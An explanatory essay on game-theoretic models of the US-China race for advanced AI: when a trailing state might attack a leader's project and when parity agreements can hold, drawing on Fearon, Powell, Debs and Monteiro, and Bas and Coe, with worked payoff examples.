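# Will the Trailing State Attack? Game-Theoretic Models of the Race for Advanced AI and of Agreements to Keep Rough Parity

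## The choices facing the two states

The race for advanced artificial intelligence is a competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to be first to build AI that would give its owner a commanding economic and military position. Such AI includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them. A number of writers have used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out how governments might behave as one of them gets close. Most of their models have two players. The leader is the state closer to a decisive AI capability, and the trailing state is its main rival.

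The leader can keep racing, or it can offer a parity agreement, an arrangement to keep either side from getting far enough ahead to dominate the other. The trailing state has four options. It can attack the leader's project with malware, saboteurs or missiles. It can wait and hope that the lead matters less than people fear. It can race harder, as the Soviet Union did after 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Or it can bargain. Real governments combine these options, negotiating while their spies copy the other side's designs, but the models treat them separately so that their results can be compared.

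### Why an attack might look like the last chance

The trailing state may consider attacking when it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let the rival impose its will despite nuclear weapons. Most military leads do not give a state that power. Those who expect AI to be different usually point to feedback, since AI that speeds up AI research could turn a gap of months into a permanent one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes this passage to dispute the conclusion Aschenbrenner drew from it.

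If Aschenbrenner is right about the stakes, a trailing state that sees the gap widening has more power to stop its rival now than it will have later. If it waits, it may end up at the winner's mercy, so attacking can be the better choice even if it is a poor gamble. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes such an attack as possibly the laggard's last hope of preventing its rival's permanent military supremacy. This reasoning holds only if the attack has a fair chance of working and domination would be worse than the war that might follow. Goldstein and Salib note that experts strongly disagree about whether a trailing state could disable the leader's AI without setting off a full-scale war.

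The leader has a motive to attack too. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that the first country with a very powerful military AI would have reason to use it before the other catches up.

Strategists distinguish preventive attacks from pre-emptive ones. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example, because Iraq had no bomb and was not about to strike. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue over how imminent the Egyptian threat was. Many writers on AI say "pre-emptive" when they mean "preventive". Goldstein and Salib do so when they warn of a "preemptive conflict" begun on the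 theory that war now is better than war later.

The United States and China also have nuclear weapons. A secure second-strike force, such as submarines carrying missiles, could survive a surprise attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. When both sides have such forces, neither can disarm the other. A decisive advantage would therefore require a way to overcome those forces, and whether AI could provide one is disputed.

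### How far apart the United States and China are

In late 2026 the United States is ahead, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how it is measured. On the main index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis replaced in late October. The gap looks modest when measured in time. Using another of the firm's indexes, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a public American model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before December 3, but warned that laboratories may have reached it earlier with private models. The lag is longer in hacking skill, which matters for sabotage. Barry, in *Open-weight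 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put China's GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached at least half a year earlier. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the overall difference in performance at about 3 percent. The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centers, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, and that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A state can therefore be only three months behind in model quality but able to run only a fraction as many copies of its models.

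### Equilibrium, and solving a game backward

A game-theoretic model of such a contest lists the players, the moves open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each possible result. The payoffs below are illustrative. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and higher numbers are better. In the first version of the game, each government must choose without knowing what the other has chosen.

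| | Trailing state waits | Trailing state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader races** | 10, −10 | −6, −5 |
| **Leader holds back** | 3, 3 | −8, −6 |

The leader does better by racing whatever the trailing state does. It gets 10 rather than 3 if the trailing state waits, and −6 rather than −8 if the trailing state attacks. If the leader races, the trailing state does better to attack (−5) than to wait (−10). The two governments therefore end up in the top right cell, which is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The result is a war that leaves both worse off than parity, which would have given them 3 each.

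Now let the leader move first, in full view.

```
Leader races
   ├─ trailing state waits     10, −10
   └─ trailing state attacks   −6,  −5
Leader holds back
   ├─ trailing state waits      3,   3
   └─ trailing state attacks   −8,  −6
```

Solving a game of this kind means working back from the last move. If the leader has raced, the trailing state attacks, as before. If the leader has held back, an attack would bring the trailing state a war and little else, so it waits. The leader can foresee both replies, so it is choosing between −6 for racing and 3 for holding back, and it holds back. The payoffs are the same as in the table, but the result is the opposite because the trailing state can now see what the leader has done before acting, and the leader cannot change its mind afterward. Both are large assumptions when the trailing state has to observe a training run inside a data center.

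### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Much of the debate about AI races concerns which of two older games they resemble. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this game with a nuclear arms race in which building the bomb lowers a state's payoff by 1 and a state that alone has the bomb can take 2 from its rival.

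| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Build** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Building yields 1 instead of 0 if the rival abstains, and −1 instead of −2 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and end up at −1, although both would get 0 if they abstained. A treaty to abstain would need some way to punish cheating, since each state gains by cheating even when it is certain that the other will comply. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation in later rounds can deter cheating, but a race for a decisive advantage may have no later rounds.

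In the stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, and the hare if not. The essay describes the decision to launch a nuclear first strike as a stag hunt when both sides have good but imperfect second-strike forces.

| | Rival refrains | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
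| **Refrain** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **Strike** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

A state that strikes alone suffers retaliation and gets −2, so it would rather refrain if its rival refrains. But if it expects to be hit, striking gets it −4 instead of −5, because it destroys some of the missiles that would have hit it. The game therefore has two equilibria, peace and mutual attack, and fear of being hit leads the states to the second by giving each a reason to attack pre-emptively. Perfectly secure forces would remove that reason, since a first strike would destroy nothing that mattered. In a stag hunt like this one, an agreement doesn't strictly need punishments, but each side must be sure that the other will refrain, which makes verification the hard part.

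Which of the two is the AI race? Aschenbrenner thought that the incentive to break any agreement would be too strong. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the essay also answers, argued that building AGI and using it are the same act, so that a state which held back would have nothing to retaliate with, and that restraint makes sense only for those who put the chance of catastrophe well above 50 percent. The essay's reply is a short calculation. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with an AI that the winner controls, and −*W* the value of losing to such an AI. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and *D* the size of the disaster for everyone if that happens. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds alone can expect

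(1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *D*.

While this is above zero, building alone beats mutual restraint and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It falls below zero, and the game becomes a stag hunt, once *q* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the crossover comes at 10 percent. With *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, and even odds of winning when both build, the payoffs to one side are these:

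| Chance of losing control | Nobody builds | Build alone | Both build | Abstain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

The crossover does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because it comes from comparing one side building alone with neither side building. Ash's figure of more than 50 percent is right only if the benefit of victory is greater than the harm of disaster. One reader of the essay thought this could be true for someone who values the long-run future enough.

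This argument answers the claim that agreement is impossible in principle, but it is less useful for analyzing an actual leader and trailing state. Each government acts on its own estimate of *q*, and one that puts it at 2 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma however worried its rival may be. The result also depends on even odds, as the essay acknowledges, because a side that expects to win may prefer an open race to mutual restraint. With the numbers above, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning prefers the race as long as *q* is below about 8 percent. The game also gives neither state the option to attack.

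### When the leader might offer parity

Goldstein and Salib compare the leader's decision to that of a runner in a ten-mile footrace where the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, may sensibly run. Two runners side by side at the starting line should call the race off if they can. So for a risk-averse state, a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. The choice of measure therefore matters, because a government that looks at the 93 days will see a close race, while one that looks at shares of computing power will see a long lead.

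A footrace has a fixed prize, but Goldstein and Salib concede that an AI race may have "momentum", with each further step ahead worth more than the last. They reply that when the two states start level, the early steps are worth little and the rival can match them. Other modelers of close races have concluded the opposite.

Two states that want parity could limit AI development or share their models. Goldstein and Salib argue that limits would be harder to accept than cuts in nuclear arsenals, because a state that gives up missiles frees money for better uses, while one that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and economic growth it might bring. Sharing would cost much less, since a finished model is computer code that anyone can copy for almost nothing. But a promise to share is hard to trust, because a state could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein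 and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory that stays ahead of every other, with the computing power for running its models split roughly equally. They admit that each government would still worry that the other was racing in secret.

That worry can be added to the earlier tree as one more move. If the trailing state waits, the leader chooses again between keeping parity, which is worth 3 to each state, and breakout, which means secretly or suddenly abandoning the agreement to race for a decisive advantage and is worth 10 to the leader and −10 to its rival. The leader would break out at this last move. The trailing state foresees this and attacks while it still can, accepting −6 to avoid −10. Since the leader then faces an attack whatever it does, it prefers to race. Both states would do better under parity, but parity fails because the leader will later have the power and the motive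 to break it. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem.

Without the extra move, if the leader's defenses are so good that attacking is worth −12 to the trailing state, the trailing state waits and the leader races unopposed. Parity lasts in this game only if the threat of attack is real enough to deter racing and the leader cannot profit from breakout, perhaps because inspectors would catch it in time. A leader sufficiently afraid of losing control of its own AI might keep to parity without any threat. More elaborate models add hidden information, nuclear forces, sabotage short of war, and technology that the leader can share by degrees. The main question about each is still under what conditions it produces an unopposed race, a race that the trailing state attacks, or lasting parity.

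## Why a state that is falling behind may attack

The commitment problem was a standard idea in the theory of war long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that because wars kill people and destroy wealth, two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. A state's expectation that it would gain more than it lost is therefore not enough to explain why it goes to war, because a settlement might bring it the same gain without the losses. An explanation of war between rational governments also has to show what kept them from settling.

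### The bargain that both sides prefer

In Fearon's simplest model, two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1 to each of them, such as a stretch of territory. Here A is the leader and B is the trailing state. If they fight, the leader wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs the leader c_A and the trailing state c_B. War is then worth *p* − c_A to the leader and 1 − *p* − c_B to the trailing state. The leader prefers peace if its share is larger than *p* − c_A, and the trailing state prefers peace if the leader's share is smaller than *p* + c_B. Since both costs are above zero, there is always a range of divisions that both states prefer to war.

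Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must recognize that there is one true probability of victory, even if they don't know what it is. Their leaders must not enjoy gambling with what is at stake. And the prize must be divisible, which a decisive advantage in AI seems not to be, since a state either can dominate its rival or cannot. Fearon thought governments could get around most problems of indivisibility by paying each other, linking one dispute to another, or drawing lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Robert Powell (2006) pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war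 over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and a destructive one, so both states would do better to draw lots with the same odds without fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the draw, and no court could make it do so.

### Secrets and bluffs

Private information can prevent the bargain. If each of the two people in Fearon's example is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon argued that rational governments with the same information should agree on the odds, so if they disagree, one must know something the other does not. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but a government that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and one that plans a surprise attack has a reason to hide its strength.

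In early 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered more over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. Governments can send more believable signals by taking burdensome steps, such as mobilizing troops, but these can themselves bring war closer. The same difficulty arises when a government cannot see what its rival's AI laboratories are building.

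### Fearon's condition for preventive war

Fearon's second explanation applies even when neither state has secrets. Suppose the two states divide a prize worth 1 in every round, forever. The leader proposes the division each time, and the trailing state accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes the whole prize from then on. The leader's chance of winning is p₁ in the first round and rises to p₂ from the second round on. Both states value next round's prize at δ times this round's, with δ between 0 and 1.

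Fearon solved the game backward. From the second round on, the leader demands as much as it can without provoking a war, which is p₂ + c_B(1 − δ). The trailing state accepts, since fighting would be no better. In the first round the leader is still relatively weak and would like to buy peace, but the most it can give up is that round's entire prize. It would also like to promise generous shares later, but both states know that it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. The trailing state therefore compares fighting now with one very good round followed by many bad ones. It attacks if

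δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and the trailing state would lose the equivalent of half of one round's prize by fighting.

| Value to the trailing state, over all rounds | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the first round | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Accept the best peace the leader can offer | 4.15 | 1.15 |
| Choice | Attack | Peace |

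When δ is 0.9, the whole future is worth ten times as much as the first round, so even a generous offer in that round does little to compensate the declining state for what follows. When δ is 0.5, the first round makes up half of the total, and handing over all of it is enough to prevent an attack. A low δ can mean that leaders care little about the future or that the first round is long. If power shifts slowly, the rising state has longer to compensate its rival, whereas a sudden jump in AI capability would leave it very little time.

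In this model the trailing state attacks because, as Fearon stressed, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, not because it fears that the leader will invade. His example was the Gulf War of 1991. An Iraq in control of Saudi as well as Kuwaiti oil would not have invaded the United States, but it could have extracted a great deal from a country that needed the oil. Similarly, a government could attack a rival's AI project without believing that the rival planned to conquer it. The model also does not require either side to be unusually greedy or to misjudge the other.

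Either of two changes would remove the motive to attack. If the trailing state could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not decline and it could wait. Alternatively, the leader could give away or limit the sources of its new strength. Fearon noted that a rising state may want to do this to avoid being attacked, and he thought this motive explained the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A parity agreement on AI would work in much the same way.

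Fearon's condition makes war look easy to provoke. With δ at 0.9 and a war costing half a round's prize, the right-hand side is only 0.005, so even a small shift is enough. This is because the trailing state bears the cost of war, c_B, only once, while the prize arrives in every round. For patient states, the cost is therefore tiny compared with the stakes. Powell criticized a later model of Fearon's for this feature and preferred to assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize forever.

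### Powell's general condition

Powell generalized the argument to any two parties that divide a stream of benefits, cannot commit to future divisions, and can each use force to secure a share. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the leader and the trailing state, respectively, can secure by fighting in round t. Let B = 1/(1 − δ) be the value of the whole stream.

In round t the leader can hand over that round's prize, worth 1. It can also promise to give up some of what comes later, but no promise is credible if it would leave the leader with less than M₁(t + 1), because the leader could get that much by fighting. Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t + 1)]. If the trailing state can secure more than this by fighting now, it fights. Rearranged, the condition for war is

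δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how much stronger the leader becomes from one round to the next. The right side is the surplus the two states save by not fighting, which is all they have to bargain with. War follows when the shift in power is larger than this surplus.

To illustrate the condition, suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, δ is 0.9, and the leader's chance of winning starts at 0.3.

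| | Leader's chance rises to 0.8 | Leader's chance rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing state can secure by fighting now | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Leader's best credible offer | 4.24 | 6.4 |
| Shift in power | 3.36 | 1.2 |
| Surplus from peace | 2 | 2 |
| Result | War | Room for a bargain |

For very patient states, Powell's condition reduces to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of victory and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the leader's chance must rise by more than 25 percentage points before the trailing state attacks. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to cause an attack, because Δ cannot exceed 1. This result is much more reassuring than Fearon's, and it means that the expected destructiveness of a war over AI matters as much as the speed of the race.

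Powell showed that pre-emptive attacks fit the same pattern. A state that holds its fire gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power toward the rival. Suppose that striking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f* and being struck first lowers it by *f*. If the states are patient and 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*, then under any division at least one of them would rather attack. When *d* is one fifth, this happens if *f* is more than 12.5 percentage points.

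Powell also described a path to war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, while a successful war would end the expense. He cited a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of holding off the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. A trailing state spending heavily to stay in an AI race could reason the same way.

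Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that existing accounts of the commitment problem explained why fighting starts but not how it resolves the problem, unless one side destroys the other. The objection matters in an AI race because, if the leader can rebuild its data centers in a year, the trailing state will face the same shift in power again, against a rival that is now an enemy.

### The attack condition

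One inequality describes the basics of the trailing state's choice. Let *a* be the chance that an attack stops the leader's project, *u* the chance that the leader will otherwise come to dominate, *L* the trailing state's loss if that happens, and *k* its loss from attacking, including any retaliation. Assume that a successful attack removes the danger and that a failed one leaves the race as it was.

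If the trailing state waits, it expects to lose *u* × *L*. If it attacks, it pays *k* for certain and faces the old danger only if the attack fails, so it expects to lose *k* + (1 − *a*) × *u* × *L*. Attacking is better when the second loss is smaller than the first, which happens when

*a* × *u* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose that the leader has an even chance of achieving domination if left alone, that the trailing state would lose 100 if dominated, and that an attack has a 60 percent chance of working. If the trailing state waits, it expects to lose 0.5 × 100 = 50. An attack reduces that expected loss by 0.6 × 50 = 30, to 20, but brings losses of its own. If those losses are 20, the trailing state expects to lose 40 in total by attacking, so it attacks. If they are 50, it expects to lose 70, so it waits. These numbers and those that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values.

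The trailing state's choice also depends on what would happen after an attack. If a failed attack spurred the leader on, raising its chance of domination from 50 to 80 percent, the benefit of attacking would fall from 30 to 18, and the trailing state would wait even at a cost of 20. It would also wait at that cost if a successful attack only delayed the project and cut the leader's chance from 50 to 25 percent, because the benefit would then be 15. A government that expects its rival to rebuild should be much more reluctant to attack than one that expects to end the project permanently.

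### What the leader does about it

Fearon's complaint about arguments from expected gain applies to the attack condition by itself. The condition specifies when attacking is better than waiting but leaves out what the leader might offer to prevent the attack. It also treats the leader's growing power as independent of what the states do, as Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war did. In an AI race, however, the leader chooses to increase its power.

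Suppose the leader moves first and the trailing state sees its choice before deciding whether to attack. The balanced status quo is worth 0 to both states, and an unopposed race is worth 40 to the leader. If the trailing state attacks, the leader's project survives with probability 0.4, so racing is worth 0.4 × 40 − *h* = 16 − *h* to the leader, where *h* is the damage the attack does to it. Parity is worth −5 to the leader, perhaps because of delayed products and the trouble of inspections, and 0 to the trailing state.

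| Cost of attacking (*k*) | Damage to the leader (*h*) | Trailing state's reply to a race | Leader's payoff from racing | Leader's payoff from parity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | Waits | 40 | −5 | Unopposed race |
| 20 | 30 | Attacks | −14 | −5 | Parity |
| 20 | 5 | Attacks | 11 | −5 | Race under attack |

When attacking costs 50, the leader knows that the trailing state will not attack, and races. When attacking costs 20, the leader accepts parity only if *h*, the harm it would suffer from an attack, is more than 21. Below that, it races even though it knows the attack is coming, because a 40 percent chance of keeping the project is worth the damage. A trailing state can thus make a credible threat and still fail to deter the leader, if its only option is low-cost sabotage that does damage the leader is willing to accept.

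The last row shows the kind of war that puzzled Fearon. The leader ends up with 11 and the trailing state with −40. Under parity they would have −5 and 0, so the leader would have to receive more than 16 to prefer parity, while the trailing state would give anything up to 40 to avoid the war. Any transfer between those figures would leave both better off. A transfer of 28, for example, would leave the leader with 23 and the trailing state with −28, each 12 better off than in the war. The transfer could be money, territory, trade concessions or freedom to act as the leader likes in a regional dispute.

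Once the leader has been paid, it keeps the 28 whether or not it honors its promise, so it again compares 11 from racing with −5 from parity, and it races. The trailing state then attacks, and its losses total 68. Since it can foresee this, it never pays. Holding the money back until the leader has given up the race for good does not help, because the leader can always start again.

Paying in installments would help if the trailing state could detect a breach and attack in time. The leader would keep to the deal as long as the remaining installments were worth more than 16 to it. But if the leader could race in secret until an attack was useless, breaking the deal would be worth 40 to it instead of 11. The remaining installments would then have to be worth more than 45, and the trailing state would rather fight than pay more than 40, so no payment could make the leader keep to the deal. Racing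 in secret would also undo parity in the middle row of the table.

Both states could gain from a deal even when attacking costs 50 and the leader races unopposed. The leader would give up the race for a little more than 45, and the trailing state would pay up to 50 to escape the risk of domination. A deal is possible because the loser would lose more from domination than the winner would gain. If the winner would gain more than the loser would lose, the trailing state would not be willing to pay enough to buy the leader out.

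### Who would enforce a promise made before superintelligence?

In September 2025 the AI policy writer Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applied Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and concluded that the commitment problem was the more dangerous. He noted that states sometimes keep agreements they would like to break, because other countries may respond to a breach by cutting trade or military cooperation. This restraint is weak, and it works only if other countries can hurt the offender. A state with a decisive advantage would, by definition, have nothing to fear from them, so nobody could make it keep its earlier promises. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay from June 2024, had already applied Fearon's argument to a state about to build a superweapon.

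In Fearon's model, the problem is much worse if the shift gives the leader a decisive advantage. In the example with δ at 0.9, the trailing state still receives 0.35 in every round after the balance has shifted, because it can threaten a war that it has some chance of winning. With a decisive advantage, p₂ is close to 1 and the trailing state's share falls to nothing. The most the leader can then offer for peace is one round's prize, worth 1, while attacking now is worth 6.5 to the trailing state.

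Delaney thought that accepting a rival's superintelligence would be far better than risking nuclear war if the rival could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that such promises have a better chance of working when adversaries are unsure that they will be dominated.

Delaney thought a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which is close to the value of *u* in the worked example. One of his readers, who had spent time on the question, put the chance below 10 percent. The reader thought that AI was unlikely to make a nuclear arsenal useless, that it would be very hard to build AI that hacks far better than the best humans, and that drone swarms could be countered. At 10 percent, the expected benefit of an attack in the example falls from 30 to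 6, so the trailing state waits even if attacking costs only 20. Another reader expected superintelligence to reach the world mainly as a harmless-looking commercial product, so rival governments would see it as they saw the spread of military computers, not the atomic bomb.

That second comment is about perception, and governments will act on their own estimates of *u*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expected many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war. They also doubted that cyberattacks would work, and found it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. But they noted that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They thought an attack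 would be much more likely if one side could plainly see the other's AI improving itself at a runaway pace.

Better information could therefore make war either more or less likely. Delaney expected that more shared knowledge of each side's capabilities would probably reduce the danger by helping the two sides agree on their relative strength, but he acknowledged that what a country learned might alarm it. In Powell's reading, Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and moved toward war as it became more certain that it could not satisfy him. The newsletter Import AI described a related dilemma for people who brief governments on AI, since officials who come to believe in powerful AI may also see a reason to attack.

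In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. They judged the probability low in absolute terms, but found that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In the more likely case, the leader would attack a trailing state that was catching up.

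## When the trailing state cannot see what the leader is building

Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war assume that both states know when the balance of power will shift and by how much. A government watching a foreign AI project knows much less. It can photograph a data center from orbit, but it can't tell from the image whether the machines inside are serving customers or training a system meant to win the race. Political scientists who study nuclear weapons have modeled this kind of ignorance. In some models a state can hide that it has a project, and in others everyone knows about the project but not how close it is to success.

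### Hiding the existence of a project

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argued in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to invest in its military. A rival can deter such a decision, but not economic growth.

In their game, one state first decides whether to pay for a project that will make it stronger later. The second state does not see this decision, but it may receive a signal that the project exists. It then decides whether to attack. If it does not, any project shifts the balance of power. In the simplified version below, the leader is the builder, there is no bargaining, and an attack always destroys the project. The payoffs are illustrative, with the leader's listed first.

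| | Trailing state waits | Trailing state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader has no project** | 0, 0 | −10, −20 |
| **Leader has a project** | 40, −60 | −40, −20 |

If the trailing state always detected a project, it would attack, because attacking gives it −20 and tolerating the project gives it −60. The leader foresees that it would get −40, so it never starts, and both states get 0. If attacking gave the trailing state less than −60, it would tolerate the project and the leader would build in the open. Visible projects are therefore deterred when the shift in power is large and attacking does the trailing state little harm, while projects that cause smaller shifts go ahead in peace. Debs and Monteiro concluded that there is no war when the decision to invest is perfectly transparent. This depends on attacks being effective, since a leader whose project is likely enough to survive may race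 anyway, as in the previous section's example.

The trailing state can deter the leader even if it might fail to detect a project. Suppose it attacks only when it has evidence, and it finds evidence of a real project with probability *s*. A leader that builds then has an expected payoff of 40(1 − *s*) − 40*s*. This is negative when *s* is above one half, so the leader does better not to build.

When *s* is below one half, neither state can safely follow a fixed policy. Let *s* be 25 percent. If the trailing state never attacked without evidence, the leader would build. But if the leader always built, the trailing state would attack even when it had seen nothing, and if the trailing state always attacked, the leader would do better not to build. In the only equilibrium, both states randomize. The leader builds 40 percent of the time, and the trailing state attacks 40 percent of the time when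 it has seen nothing. A trailing state with no evidence then puts the chance of a hidden project at one in three, so waiting and attacking have the same expected payoff.

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| No project, peace | 36% |
| No project, attack by mistake | 24% |
| Project detected and attacked | 10% |
| Project not detected but attacked anyway | 12% |
| Project succeeds in secret | 18% |

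War breaks out 46 percent of the time, and in more than half of those wars the leader has no project to destroy. Secrecy also hurts the leader, whose expected payoff is −4, compared with 0 if it could hide nothing. A leader with no project would gain by proving that it has none, if it could.

Lowering the trailing state's cost of attacking discourages the leader from building but leads to more mistaken attacks. If the cost falls from 20 to 10, the leader builds only 21 percent of the time, but mistaken attacks rise from 24 to 32 percent, because the trailing state attacks on suspicion as often as before while the leader is less often building. Debs and Monteiro illustrated their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which found no active nuclear weapons program.

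### Hiding how far a project has got

American and Chinese laboratories are known to be working on advanced AI, but they can hide how close they are to building it. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models a contest in which each state knows that the other is trying to get a new weapon, and chance determines when each succeeds.

One version starts with a state that already has the weapon, such as a leader that has reached AGI and is watching its rival catch up. Let *p* be its chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and *p*′ its chance once both have it. War costs the two states *c*₁ and *c*₂ in every round from then on, δ discounts later rounds as in Fearon's model, and λ is the chance that the rival gets the weapon in any one round. Because of the commitment problem, the most the rival can offer is the entire prize for as long as it remains weak. The holder attacks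 if

[δλ / (1 − δ)] × [(*p* − *p*′) − (*c*₁ + *c*₂)] > 1 − *p* + *c*₁.

The right side is what the holder gives up this round by fighting when it could have had the whole prize. The left side is what it expects to save later by fighting now. If the shift in power is smaller than the combined cost of war, the left side is negative and the holder never attacks. Even a large shift leads to an attack only if it is likely enough. With *p* at 0.9, *p*′ at 0.5, both costs at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the holder attacks only if its rival has more than an 11 percent chance of success per round.

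In a second version of Bas and Coe's model, neither state has the weapon yet, which is closer to the position of a trailing state today. A trailing state that expects the leader to get the weapon first may attack before either has it. Fearon's declining state feared only the peace terms it would later have to accept, but here the trailing state can also reasonably fear a later war, because whichever state gets the weapon first may attack to keep its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. A trailing state that believes this has another reason to attack early.

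Bas and Coe thought such early wars would be rare when governments do not know what the next technology will do, since most new technologies change the balance of power only a little. Such wars become more likely when governments expect a known technology with large effects. Governments have no earlier AGI to learn from, so a convincing demonstration could do more to provoke an attack than years of predictions.

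The model's historical examples are suggestive. In New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes that had bought muskets from European ships attacked tribes that had none. The Musket Wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes knew their advantage would be brief, but muskets also made conquest easier, which could explain much of the fighting by itself. For a war that began before either side had the weapon, they cite the Six-Day War of 1967, the usual example of a pre-emptive attack. They draw on recent, disputed historical work that gives Israel's nuclear program a larger role in causing the war, including the claim that Israel read Egyptian troop movements as preparation for an attack on the program.

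### Why a state may watch and wait

A project's chance of success usually rises as it advances, so a state willing to attack may still prefer to wait. Suppose the state loses 20 if it attacks and 60 if its rival succeeds, and gains 4 by putting off the war for a year. Waiting risks an extra loss of 40, so the state waits as long as the rival's chance of success in the coming year is below 10 percent. If the yearly chances are 2, 5, 8 and 15 percent, it attacks at the start of the fourth year. By then there is a 14 percent chance that the rival has already succeeded.

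Bas and Coe used this reasoning to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had the bomb. American intelligence thought a first Soviet test most likely by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. The test came in 1949. Some historians have attributed American restraint to the weakness of the postwar army, the small number of bombs, or moral objections to an unprovoked war. Bas and Coe replied that the United States took only two years to rearm once it began, so it could have been ready by 1948 if it had thought the danger was near. They acknowledged that their model could not settle which explanation was right.

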